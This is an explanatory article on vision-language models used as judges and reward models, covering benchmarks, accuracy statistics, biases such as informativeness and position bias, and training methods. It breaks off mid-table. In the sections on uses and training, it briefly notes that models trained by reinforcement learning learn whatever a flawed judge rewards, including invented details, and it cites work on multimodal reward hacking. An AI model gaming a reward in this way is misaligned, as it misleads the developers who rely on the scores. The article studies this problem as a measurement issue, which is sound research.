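# Self-improving vision-language judges and the accuracy of multimodal reward models

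## What a vision-language judge does

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and solve problems that come with a diagram. A simple program can check some of this output, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, which has one right letter. But a photograph has many acceptable descriptions and even more that contain a mistake, so somebody has to check each description against the picture.

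A vision-language judge is a vision-language model (VLM) that receives an image, a request and one or more candidate answers. It writes which answer is better or how good an answer is, usually after a few sentences of reasoning. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, choose among outputs and train new models, so a judge's errors affect all three.

### One pair and its verdict

In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a photograph shows a black cat lying on a black laptop, and the request is for a description with close attention to detail. One answer is a single plain sentence describing a black cat with a white belly lying across the keyboard of an open laptop. The other answer is livelier and mentions a white patch on the chest, attentive ears, and fur that stands out against the silver computer. The laptop is not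 silver, and the human-checked label favours the plain sentence.

Two answers like these, written for the same request, form a preference pair when one is labelled better (the chosen answer) and the other worse (the rejected answer). The judge sees both answers without the labels. In this case the judge was Phi-4-Multimodal, a small VLM from Microsoft, and it picked the wrong answer. It wrote that the plain sentence "misses some details", among them "the silver color of the laptop", so it faulted the correct answer for leaving out an invented detail. Yet when the same model described the photograph, it wrote that the laptop was black. Once it had that description to compare against, it reversed its verdict and cited the other answer's colour error as the reason. Zou and colleagues use the term "informativeness bias" for this pull towards the answer that offers more information.

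Any VLM can act as a judge if prompted to. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. The model must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard their order, length and names. It must then write its comparison and end with the letter A or B in double square brackets, which a program can extract. Of the six criteria, only accuracy clearly requires looking at the image; a judge can assess most of the others from the text alone.

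The usual measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which it picks the chosen answer. For *N* pairs, each with a question *Q*, an image *I*, a chosen answer *y*ᶜ and a rejected answer *y*ʳ, and a judge *f* that returns one of the two answers, it is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise. A coin toss would score 50%, so 50% and not zero is the level that means "no information". A judge can also score well below it, if something about the wrong answers attracts it consistently. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, tested judges on questions such as whether a pictured person is rich or poor, to which the right answer is "unclear". Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, picked the right answer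 in only 20.9% of those pairs.

### Scores, reasons and comparisons

A judge is a type of reward model, meaning any model whose output serves as a measure of answer quality. The main alternative is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer and no written reasons. *MSRL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal reward models, uses the terms "generative" for judges and "discriminative" for scalar models.

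A scalar reward model usually starts life as a VLM too. Its developers take off the final layer, which would choose the next word, and put in a small component that turns the model's internal representation of the image, request and answer into a single number *r*. *PosterReward* (2026) lists IXC-2.5-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward among the multimodal models of this design, all of which learned from large sets of human-annotated preference pairs. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which turns the gap between two numbers into a probability that the chosen answer wins:

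$$P(y^c \text{ beats } y^r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^c - r^r)}}$$

Training raises this probability across the pairs, which increases the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. Pairwise accuracy also applies to scalar models, where a pair counts as correct if the chosen answer has the higher score.

Training algorithms can use a single number directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists this as an advantage of scalar rewards and poor interpretability as a disadvantage. It also describes hybrids that produce both a number and a critique. An example from Lin and colleagues shows why written reasons are useful. Two answers described a photograph of a red double-decker bus, and one had the colour right while the other called the bus blue. An early version of their judge picked the right answer, but its reasons credited both answers with accurate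 information and preferred the correct one for being "more detailed and engaging". A scalar model with the same weakness would have given the correct answer a higher number, and nobody could have told from the number that the colour had played no part. However, written reasons are also model output, and they may not be what produced the verdict.

Reward models also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once. Pointwise scoring rates each answer on its own, and pairwise scoring compares two and picks one. Scalar models normally work pointwise, while a judge can do either, depending on the prompt.

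When there are many answers, scoring each one separately takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Eight answers need eight scores or 28 comparisons, and sixteen need sixteen scores or 120 comparisons. Comparisons can also be inconsistent. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated images, found that verdicts often flipped when the two candidates changed places, especially with smaller models, and it uses separate scores in training partly for that reason. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that separate scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

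Studies disagree on whether judges are more accurate when they compare two answers or score each one separately. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), generative judges did significantly better when they compared answers. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) found the opposite overall for two judges trained from the same VLM. The judge that scored answers separately reached 52.9% accuracy and the one that compared them reached 47.4%, although the comparing judge did better on reasoning questions. That test used a single model family and pairs selected to be hard, so it does not overturn the *Omni-Reward* result. According to another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the choice depends on the purpose, with separate scores suited to tasks where each candidate needs its own value and comparisons to tasks where the relative order matters.

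### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

The simplest use of a judge is ranking models. Two VLMs answer the same requests, the judge compares their answers, and each model is ranked by the share of comparisons it wins. Random errors make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose one model gives the better answer 70% of the time, and the judge is right on 75% of pairs regardless of which model wrote the better answer. The stronger model then appears to win only 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). Systematic errors are more harmful because they can change the order. If a judge favours rich detail, as in the cat example, a model that adds plausible but invented details can overtake a more careful one, and a larger test set will not correct this.

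In best-of-N selection, a model generates *N* answers to one request and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest. If the judge ranks them wrongly, the user gets a worse answer than the best one available, but the error affects only that request because the model does not change. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one has a feature that misleads the judge.

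The third use is training, and later sections refer to two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce, to make those outputs more probable. To train a judge this way, developers supply an image, a request and two answers as the input, and a written comparison with the right verdict as the output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a reward model or a fixed rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to write the ideal output, but the model learns to produce whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

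Developers often use the two methods in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe in which developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use the reward model to score the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example in which a judge replaces the reward model. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, reads the image, the request and the answer, then marks the answer as grounded in the image (+2.0 points), partially grounded (+0.5) or not grounded (−2.0). Half of this score is added to the other terms in the total reward, so marking an invented answer as grounded makes the reward 2 points too high. The system also stores each verdict and reuses it for the same answer to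 the same image, which saves computing time but repeats any mistake.

An experiment in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) indicates how much training can depend on the judge's accuracy. The method trains a VLM on questions without known answers, using a reward that combines a judge's scores with a vote among the model's own answers. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the judge's scores among the answers to each question, so that the scores no longer had anything to do with correctness. On ImageNet-Sketch, which tests recognition of objects in sketches, accuracy was 20.2 points lower than with the intact reward and lower than before training. Accuracy also fell below its starting level on OCR-VQA, which asks about text in images. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 29.1% before training. Shuffling is an extreme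 case, since even a mediocre judge's scores carry some information. But unlike a bad ranking or selection, the harm from training on bad scores stays in the model after the judge is no longer used.

### Where the practice came from

The use of models as judges began with text. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether strong language models could replace people in rating chatbots, because the automatic measures of the time could not score open-ended replies well. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected about 30,000 votes from users of a public website, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The idea spread quickly, and the November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook treats "LLM-as-a-judge" as another name for generative reward modelling.

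*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark of multimodal judges. Six VLMs wrote answers to 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction, and the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, compared two answers, and ranked batches. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements. GPT-4V, the strongest judge at the time, matched the human choice in 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded and in 63.6% when they were allowed. Its 1-to-5 scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Google's Gemini gave most answers about 4 points and rarely gave 1 or 2. Newer models have long since replaced all of those in the study, but comparing two answers became the standard format for later benchmarks.

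### Why human labels run short

All of this depends on people who can tell which answer in a pair is better, and their time is expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga and colleagues offered expert annotators $250 an hour, and three of them judged each example that needed a human label. The team then discarded 40% of the samples in the knowledge and mathematics categories because the experts found flaws in reasoning that had led to a correct final answer. For *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues report about 65 seconds of work per pair, but only 932 of the 3,785 pairs they checked in that part of the benchmark were kept. That is more than four minutes per usable pair, not counting any second reading.

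A benchmark needs a few thousand pairs, but training a judge can take many more. Lin and colleagues, who started from 100,000 prompts, estimate that human labels equivalent to their training data would have cost $500,000 to $1 million, compared with roughly 400 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors for their own method. They don't break the estimate down, but at 65 seconds a pair and $250 an hour, one reading of 100,000 pairs would cost about $450,000. Their figure is therefore plausible at expert rates and probably high for ordinary captions, which need no specialist. They estimate that buying labels from GPT-4 would have cost only $5,000 to $10,000, so independence from a stronger model is a better reason than money to choose their method over GPT-4 labels.

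Labels also become less useful over time. A preference pair records the mistakes that models made when it was collected, and as models improve, those mistakes become rare and easy to spot. Lin and colleagues assert this without measuring it, but a check by Li and colleagues gives it some support. When they drew pairs at random, without selecting for difficulty, Google's Gemini models of 2024 already judged more than 95% of them correctly. A strong judge can learn little from such pairs, and having people label a new collection for every generation of models would incur the full cost each time. Lin and colleagues instead had a VLM write the answers and deliberately make some of them worse, so that each pair came with a label and the model could produce new pairs whenever they were needed.

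## How the accuracy of a judge is measured

A model can generate its own training pairs, but developers still need pairs with human-checked labels to measure the resulting judge's accuracy. For text answers, most of these tests use VL-RewardBench, from 2024, or Multimodal RewardBench, from February 2025. (A successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, covers generated images and mixed text-and-image answers.) The two original benchmarks both use pairwise accuracy, but their scores are not directly comparable. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 40.2% on the English version of VL-RewardBench and 60.5% on that of Multimodal RewardBench. Much of this gap comes from how each benchmark's developers chose the pairs.

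### How VL-RewardBench selects hard pairs

Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench from seven existing datasets and divided its 1,250 pairs into three groups:

- The 183 general pairs contain everyday requests about images. They come from VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V chose the better answer, and WildVision, in which visitors to a public website did.
- The 749 hallucination pairs test whether a judge notices content that the image does not show. They come from the datasets POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V.
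- The 318 reasoning pairs use exam-style questions from MMMU-Pro and mathematics problems with diagrams from MathVerse.

For the general and hallucination groups, Li and colleagues wanted pairs that would stay difficult as models improved. They used four small VLMs as judges: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. They kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong, which left 3,785. They reasoned that a mistake shared by four models probably reflects a common weakness, so larger models would make it too.

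However, four models can also disagree with a label because the label is wrong. The filter therefore collects labelling mistakes along with hard cases, so the human check that followed matters more than it would for a random sample. Three of the authors removed a pair if its label was wrong, both answers were incorrect, the answers differed only in style, the image was poor, or the question needed more than graduate-level knowledge. Two more authors reviewed the rest. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter of those on which all four models had disagreed with the label.

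The reasoning questions had known answers but no preference pairs, so Li and colleagues collected responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paired those whose word counts differed by less than about 10%. GPT-4o drafted a label for each of 1,204 pairs. People checked the drafts against the known answers and kept 318 pairs. No small model filtered this group, which affects how its scores compare with those of the other two groups.

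### Why small models score below 50%

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% on VL-RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It was one of the four models used to filter the general and hallucination pairs, so it had already misjudged every pair that was kept. Its accuracy works out to about 22% on those 932 pairs, compared with 51.1% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs.

The model scores 22% on the filtered pairs, rather than zero, because its verdicts vary from run to run. Some pairs got through the filter only because the model guessed wrongly that time, and it gets about half of those right on a second attempt. If it had been guessing on all the pairs, it would have scored about 50% the second time, so a score of 22% means that it consistently prefers the wrong answer in many of them.

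Models outside the filter also scored low. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, scored 28.2%, and even Qwen2-VL-72B, ten times the size of the Qwen2-VL model in the filter, scored only 39.5%. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) lists the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 31.9%. These scores support the idea behind the filter, that small models make the same mistakes.

It also makes improvements hard to interpret. If training removed Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for the wrong answers and left it choosing at random on the 932 filtered pairs, its overall score would rise from 28.3% to about 50%, although it still could not tell which answer was better. A judge that learned to judge half of the pairs correctly but still failed on the rest would also score 50%. Losing a shared error is useful, since a judge that reliably rewards invented details does more harm than a random one. But only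 a score clearly above 50% shows that a judge can recognise the better answer in these pairs.

The filter also means that a score on VL-RewardBench doesn't estimate how often a judge errs on typical pairs. Gemini models exceeded 95% on the randomly drawn pairs mentioned earlier, which had the same mix of tasks, but on the benchmark itself Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67.2%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on the benchmark, but Li and colleagues found that judges consistently scored above 50% on the random pairs.

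### Six areas in Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga and colleagues did not select pairs that judges had failed. They aimed for wide coverage, with 5,211 pairs in six areas.

| Area | Pairs | Difference between the two answers | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | One is correct and the other has a major error | Three annotators |
| General preference | 654 | Both are correct or both incorrect, but people prefer one | Three annotators |
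| Knowledge | 630 | Right or wrong solution to an exam question | Answer key and subject experts |
| Reasoning | 1,096 | Right or wrong solution in mathematics (514) or code (582) | Answer key and experts for mathematics, reference code for the rest |
| Safety | 1,008 | Unbiased or biased answer (508), right or wrong verdict on a hateful meme (500) | Existing labels |
| Visual question answering | 1,200 | Right or wrong short answer | Answer key |

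Six VLMs wrote the long answers in the two general areas. For each request, Yasunaga and colleagues picked two of the models at random, and three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and said which was better. The team dropped pairs that the majority considered equal and pairs on which all three annotators disagreed. For knowledge and mathematics, one model answered each question ten times, and the team paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers then had the same style, so a judge could not choose between them by style.

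The team discarded questions that the answering model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, about 20% of the total. This removes very easy and very hard questions but doesn't select for pairs that mislead judges. Weak judges therefore scored close to 50% overall, with LLaVA-1.5-13B at 48.9% and Llama-3.2-11B at 52.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the highest score at 72.0%, and GPT-4o followed with 71.5%.

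### Order, repeated votes and averages

Many judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the two answers when they built the benchmark and asked for one verdict per pair. Laskar and colleagues asked for a verdict in each order and averaged the two accuracies. Li and colleagues asked five times, with a random order each time, and took the majority verdict. A judge that always picked the first answer would score about 50% under all three methods, but 0% under a stricter rule that required the right verdict in both orders. Laskar and colleagues count unreadable output as wrong, so a model also loses points for ignoring the requested format.

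Repeated voting has an effect that is easy to overlook. If each verdict on a pair is independently right with probability *p*, the majority of five is right with probability

$$P_5 = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

This gives 68% for *p* = 0.6 but 32% for *p* = 0.4. Voting therefore strengthens the judge's existing tendency, even when that tendency is wrong.

Li and colleagues varied the number of votes from one to nine. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. Between one vote and five, the average fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and by 2.6 for Molmo-72B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These losses surprised Li and colleagues, who suggested that repeated sampling, which helps language models on text tasks, may not carry over to judging images. The formula offers a simpler explanation.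 These models tend to choose the wrong answer on the filtered pairs, so extra votes make a wrong verdict more likely. The same models should gain from voting on pairs that they usually judge correctly.

After the votes come the averages. Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench counts every pair equally, so the hallucination group makes up 60% of the score and the general group only 15%. The macro average gives each group a third:

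$$\text{Overall} = \frac{183\,a_G + 749\,a_H + 318\,a_R}{1250} \qquad \text{Macro} = \frac{a_G + a_H + a_R}{3}$$

where *a* is the accuracy on the general (*G*), hallucination (*H*) and reasoning (*R*) pairs. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because the groups are so uneven. The choice can reverse a ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.9 points overall, with 67.2% against 66.3%, but behind by 4.0 points in the macro average, with 62.5% against 66.5%. The difference comes mostly from the general pairs, of which Claude judged 68.1% correctly and Gemini 50.8%.

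Scores on Multimodal RewardBench need similar care. A restrictive licence kept Yasunaga and colleagues from releasing the 500 meme pairs, so other researchers have only 4,711 pairs. GPT-4o's score rises from the original 71.5% to 72.8% on the released pairs, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Chen, Huang and colleagues instead give GPT-4o 70.8%, the unweighted mean of its scores in the seven released categories. However, the 69.0% they report for their own reward model matches an average weighted by the number of pairs. If both scores are weighted this way, GPT-4o leads by 3.8 points rather than 1.8.

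### How far chance can move a score

Even a perfectly run test covers only a sample of the pairs that a judge might meet. If the pairs are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *N* pairs is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the judge's true accuracy. At an accuracy of 50%, where the error is largest, the results are:

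| Set | Pairs | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, all | 1,250 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| General | 183 | 3.7 points | ±7.2 points |
| Hallucination | 749 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |
| Reasoning | 318 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Macro average of the three | 1,250 | 1.7 points | ±3.3 points |

A judge must score about 57% on the general pairs before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's 49.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 50.8% are both compatible with guessing, and the gap between them is too small to show which is better. The macro average is less precise than overall accuracy because it gives the smallest group a third of the weight.

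Comparing two judges adds the uncertainty of both. If their errors were independent, two judges near 50% on VL-RewardBench would need to differ by about 3.9 points. They judge the same pairs, though, and the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If exactly one of the judges is right on a share *d* of the pairs, and their accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is

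$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{N}}$$

With *d* = 20%, a difference of about 2.5 points is enough to separate two judges. This calculation requires each judge's verdict on every pair. Li, Fan and colleagues could not use it to compare their models with GPT-4o because the benchmark papers published only totals. On Multimodal RewardBench, their largest model scored 73.3% and GPT-4o scored 72.8%. They calculate that separating the two would take 13 times as many pairs as the benchmark has.

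These ranges don't account for wrong labels, differences in the prompt, or differences between the benchmark's pairs and those in a particular application, so they are only a lower bound on a score's uncertainty.

### Perception, reasoning and safety

Li and colleagues sorted 895 of the filtered pairs by type of error to find out which mistakes judges miss. Of these, 531 had errors about whether an object was present, 184 had recognition errors such as misread text or a misidentified scene, 69 had errors about attributes such as colour, and 60 had counting errors. GPT-4o-mini picked the wrong answer in 67.9% of the pairs about an object's presence, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so in 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on the reasoning pairs was 41.8%. They concluded that the main bottleneck was basic perception rather than reasoning.

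The comparison is unfair because the perception pairs had gone through the small-model filter and the reasoning pairs had not. A judge equally good at both would still have scored lower on the perception pairs. Multimodal RewardBench has no such filter, and its three best judges did better on perception than on reasoning. They scored 86% to 87% on visual question answering, about 68% to 69% on mathematics and 56% to 65% on code. But those visual questions have short answers, one right and one wrong, which are probably easier to check than a long description. Neither benchmark shows whether perception or reasoning is harder to judge. The error analysis shows, however, that large models still shared many of the small models' perceptual mistakes in 2024.

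The weakest results on Multimodal RewardBench were in safety. On the meme pairs, where the judge had to recognise the correct yes-or-no verdict on whether a meme was mean, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 60.6%, and most open models were close to 50%. On the bias pairs, such as the earlier rich-or-poor question, scores ranged from 20.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yasunaga and colleagues collected the commercial models' answers in December 2024, so these results are about two years old and are weak evidence about current models. Later studies lack the meme data, so they can't easily update that result. For bias, Chen, Huang and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.0%, slightly below its predecessor's 76.8%.

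The right answer in the bias pairs is always "unclear", so a judge can score very well or very badly because of a superficial preference. A high score therefore does not necessarily show any awareness of bias. Li, Fan and colleagues trained small scoring layers on top of otherwise unchanged VLMs, using the same method for each size. The layer on a 2-billion-parameter model judged 99.8% of the bias pairs correctly, compared with 18.7% for the layer on an 8-billion-parameter model. In repeated runs, the smaller model's scores tended to fall as answers got longer, while the larger model's tended to rise. The researchers concluded that the category measured a preference about length, and left it out when comparing their own models.

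### Newer models and the remaining room

Laskar and colleagues tested newer general-purpose models. On the English pairs of VL-RewardBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81.7%, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash both scored 78.6%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.6%. Other recent models scored much lower, including Claude-4.5-Haiku at 54.6%. The scores by group are available only as averages over the study's 25 languages, but GPT-5's overall average of 81.3% is almost the same as its English score.

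| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro | Tested or listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% | 33.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% | 43.0% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% | Li and colleagues |
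| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 66.5% | Chen, Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (25 languages) | 49.7% | 73.4% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 63.9% | Laskar and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (25 languages) | 60.9% | 83.6% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 77.4% | Laskar and colleagues |

The models in this table are all older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so a general-purpose judge can probably now score higher than GPT-5 does here. GPT-5 scores much higher than GPT-4o. Both models score lowest on the general pairs, where GPT-5's lead is also smaller (about 12 points) than on the hallucination pairs (16) or the reasoning pairs (17).

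The highest score worth aiming for depends on how reliable the labels are. Li and colleagues had people label 100 pairs independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from chance. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.70. If the two labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.70 would mean that annotators agreed on 85% of response pairs. If they also made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 92% of the time. The final labels should be more accurate, since a second group reviewed them and the team discussed disagreements. By this rough estimate, GPT-5 is still about ten points less accurate than a single careful annotator, so scores on VL-RewardBench can still rise somewhat.

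Multimodal RewardBench seems to leave more room for improvement. Laskar and colleagues left GPT-5 out of that test because of its cost, and the best model they ran, GPT-5-Mini, scored 71.3% in English. That is no better than GPT-4o's 72.8% on the released pairs, although GPT-5-Mini beats GPT-4o by almost 13 points on VL-RewardBench. Errors in the labels are unlikely to limit the score. In 75% of cases, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

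*Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.6% for a trained judge with 7 billion parameters, also well above 72%. Its scores may not be on the same scale as those of Laskar and colleagues. It gives 71.0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B when that model follows criteria that it wrote itself, while Laskar and colleagues give only 63.2% for the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Differences in prompting or scoring could account for much of that gap, so the 14-point difference between the trained judge and GPT-5-Mini may not be due to skill alone.

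### Test pairs in the training data

A judge can also score well because it was trained on the test material. This risk is especially high for VL-RewardBench, since five of its seven sources are public preference datasets that developers also use for training. Li, Fan and colleagues compared image fingerprints and exact prompts, and found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released version overlap with the training data of RLAIF-V. On those pairs, models trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on the data. Only 18 pairs of Multimodal RewardBench overlapped with RLAIF-V.

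The overlap is large enough to change a ranking. On all of VL-RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on RLAIF-V scored 73.5%, while the same base model with a scoring layer trained on altered captions scored 70.9%. On the 921 pairs without overlap, the model trained on RLAIF-V scored lower than the other, at 72.7% compared with 74.7%. The same check would be useful for other trained judges. Qiu and colleagues trained partly on RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and the training data of Chen, Huang and colleagues includes both, plus VLFeedback and WildVision.

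Outsiders can't run this check on GPT-5 and other commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data. The benchmark's images, answers and labels were public before GPT-5 came out, so contamination is possible, but GPT-5's score alone is not evidence of it. New pairs, built the same way from images that no model could have seen, would be a better test.

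## Training judges on labels from people and stronger models

Most of the trained models on these benchmarks learned from preference pairs labelled by people or by a stronger VLM, called a teacher. Scalar models learn to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, while judges learn to write a verdict that matches the label. A judge that generates its own training data has to compete with these models on accuracy and cost.

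### The Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar model trains by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model scores a pair wrongly. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability introduced earlier:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^c - r^r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If a model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2, the gap is 1, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training widens the gap in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. At a gap of 3 this value is below 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

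Wrong labels do the most damage for the same reason. If the model rightly prefers one answer by 3 points and the label marks the other as better, the force is 0.95, close to its maximum. The loss also treats a slight preference like an obvious one. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left out pairs of nearly equal quality because their labels are ambiguous.

### Three scalar models

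Skywork-VL Reward is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its developers started with three public datasets, one of them text-only, and removed duplicates and pairs whose labels seemed doubtful given GPT-4o's judgments. They trained a preliminary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs. When that model gave the chosen answer a low score, or a score close to the rejected answer's, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. Finally, they added human comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems. The final dataset has about 190,000 pairs. The rewriting makes it clearer which answer is better, but it also gives many chosen answers GPT-4o's style, which the model could learn to reward regardless of quality.

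IXC-2.5-Reward, from January 2025, was trained on more than a million answer pairs labeled by GPT-4o and by programs that check answers. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify as a weakness that a single model wrote all the rejected answers in some parts of this data. On VL-RewardBench, IXC-2.5-Reward scored 84.7% on the general pairs but only 62.5% on the hallucination pairs.

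*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, four of them text-only, and tested several designs for the component that produces the score. One layer gave 71.2% on VL-RewardBench, two layers with a nonlinear function between them gave 76.5%, and four layers gave 69.1%. The design probably matters less than these results suggest, because DT2IT-MRM later reached 83.5% with a single layer and better data.

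*PosterReward* describes the training data of all three models as human-annotated, but AI models supplied many of the labels.

### Learning from a teacher's verdicts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to reproduce a teacher's verdicts and usually its reasons. LLaVA-Critic (2024) established this approach for VLMs. Its dataset has 113,000 examples in which GPT-4o scored single answers or ranked several, often with an explanation. The explanations for pairs of answers followed five fixed criteria.

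In the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, this training raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 14.7 points for a judge that scored answers separately and by 9.2 points for one that compared them. Both started at about 38%, so the gains only brought them close to the level of guessing.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a judge and a scalar model on the same set of about 200,000 pairs, starting both from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge wrote only the number of the better answer. It averaged 69.3% across the categories of Multimodal RewardBench, against 64.5% for the scalar model, but its macro average on VL-RewardBench was lower, at 73.1% against 75.6%. The judge's lead on Multimodal RewardBench came almost entirely from the bias pairs, which may measure a preference about length. Without them, the judge averaged 68.3% and the scalar model 68.1%. A third model, which wrote a critique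 and then turned it into a score, did worse than the scalar model on both benchmarks. The researchers blamed the quality of its critiques, which it had learned from GPT-4o.

On this evidence, neither format is more accurate when the training pairs are the same, but scalar models are faster. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that Skywork-VL Reward took 0.22 GPU-hours to score all of VL-RewardBench, while UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasons at length, took 0.52.

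### Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

With reinforcement learning, a label is enough to train a judge, which writes its own reasons and earns a reward when its verdict is right. Three of the four judges below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several judgments of the same pair and measures each reward *r*ᵢ against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

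Training makes judgments with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. If six of the eight judgments on a pair are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, the right ones have an *A* of +0.58 and the wrong ones have an *A* of −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every *A* is zero and the pair has no effect on training, so developers look for pairs that the judge sometimes gets wrong.

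In the reward formulas, "verdict" is 1 if the judge picks the labelled answer, and "format" is 1 if the output has the required structure. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Judge | Reward | Wrong verdict in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | verdict × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format | 0.5 out of 2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | verdict + format | 1 out of 2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 0.9 × verdict + 0.1 × format | 0.1 out of 1 |
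| MT-RL-Judge | (1 − α) × verdict + α × format | α out of 1 |

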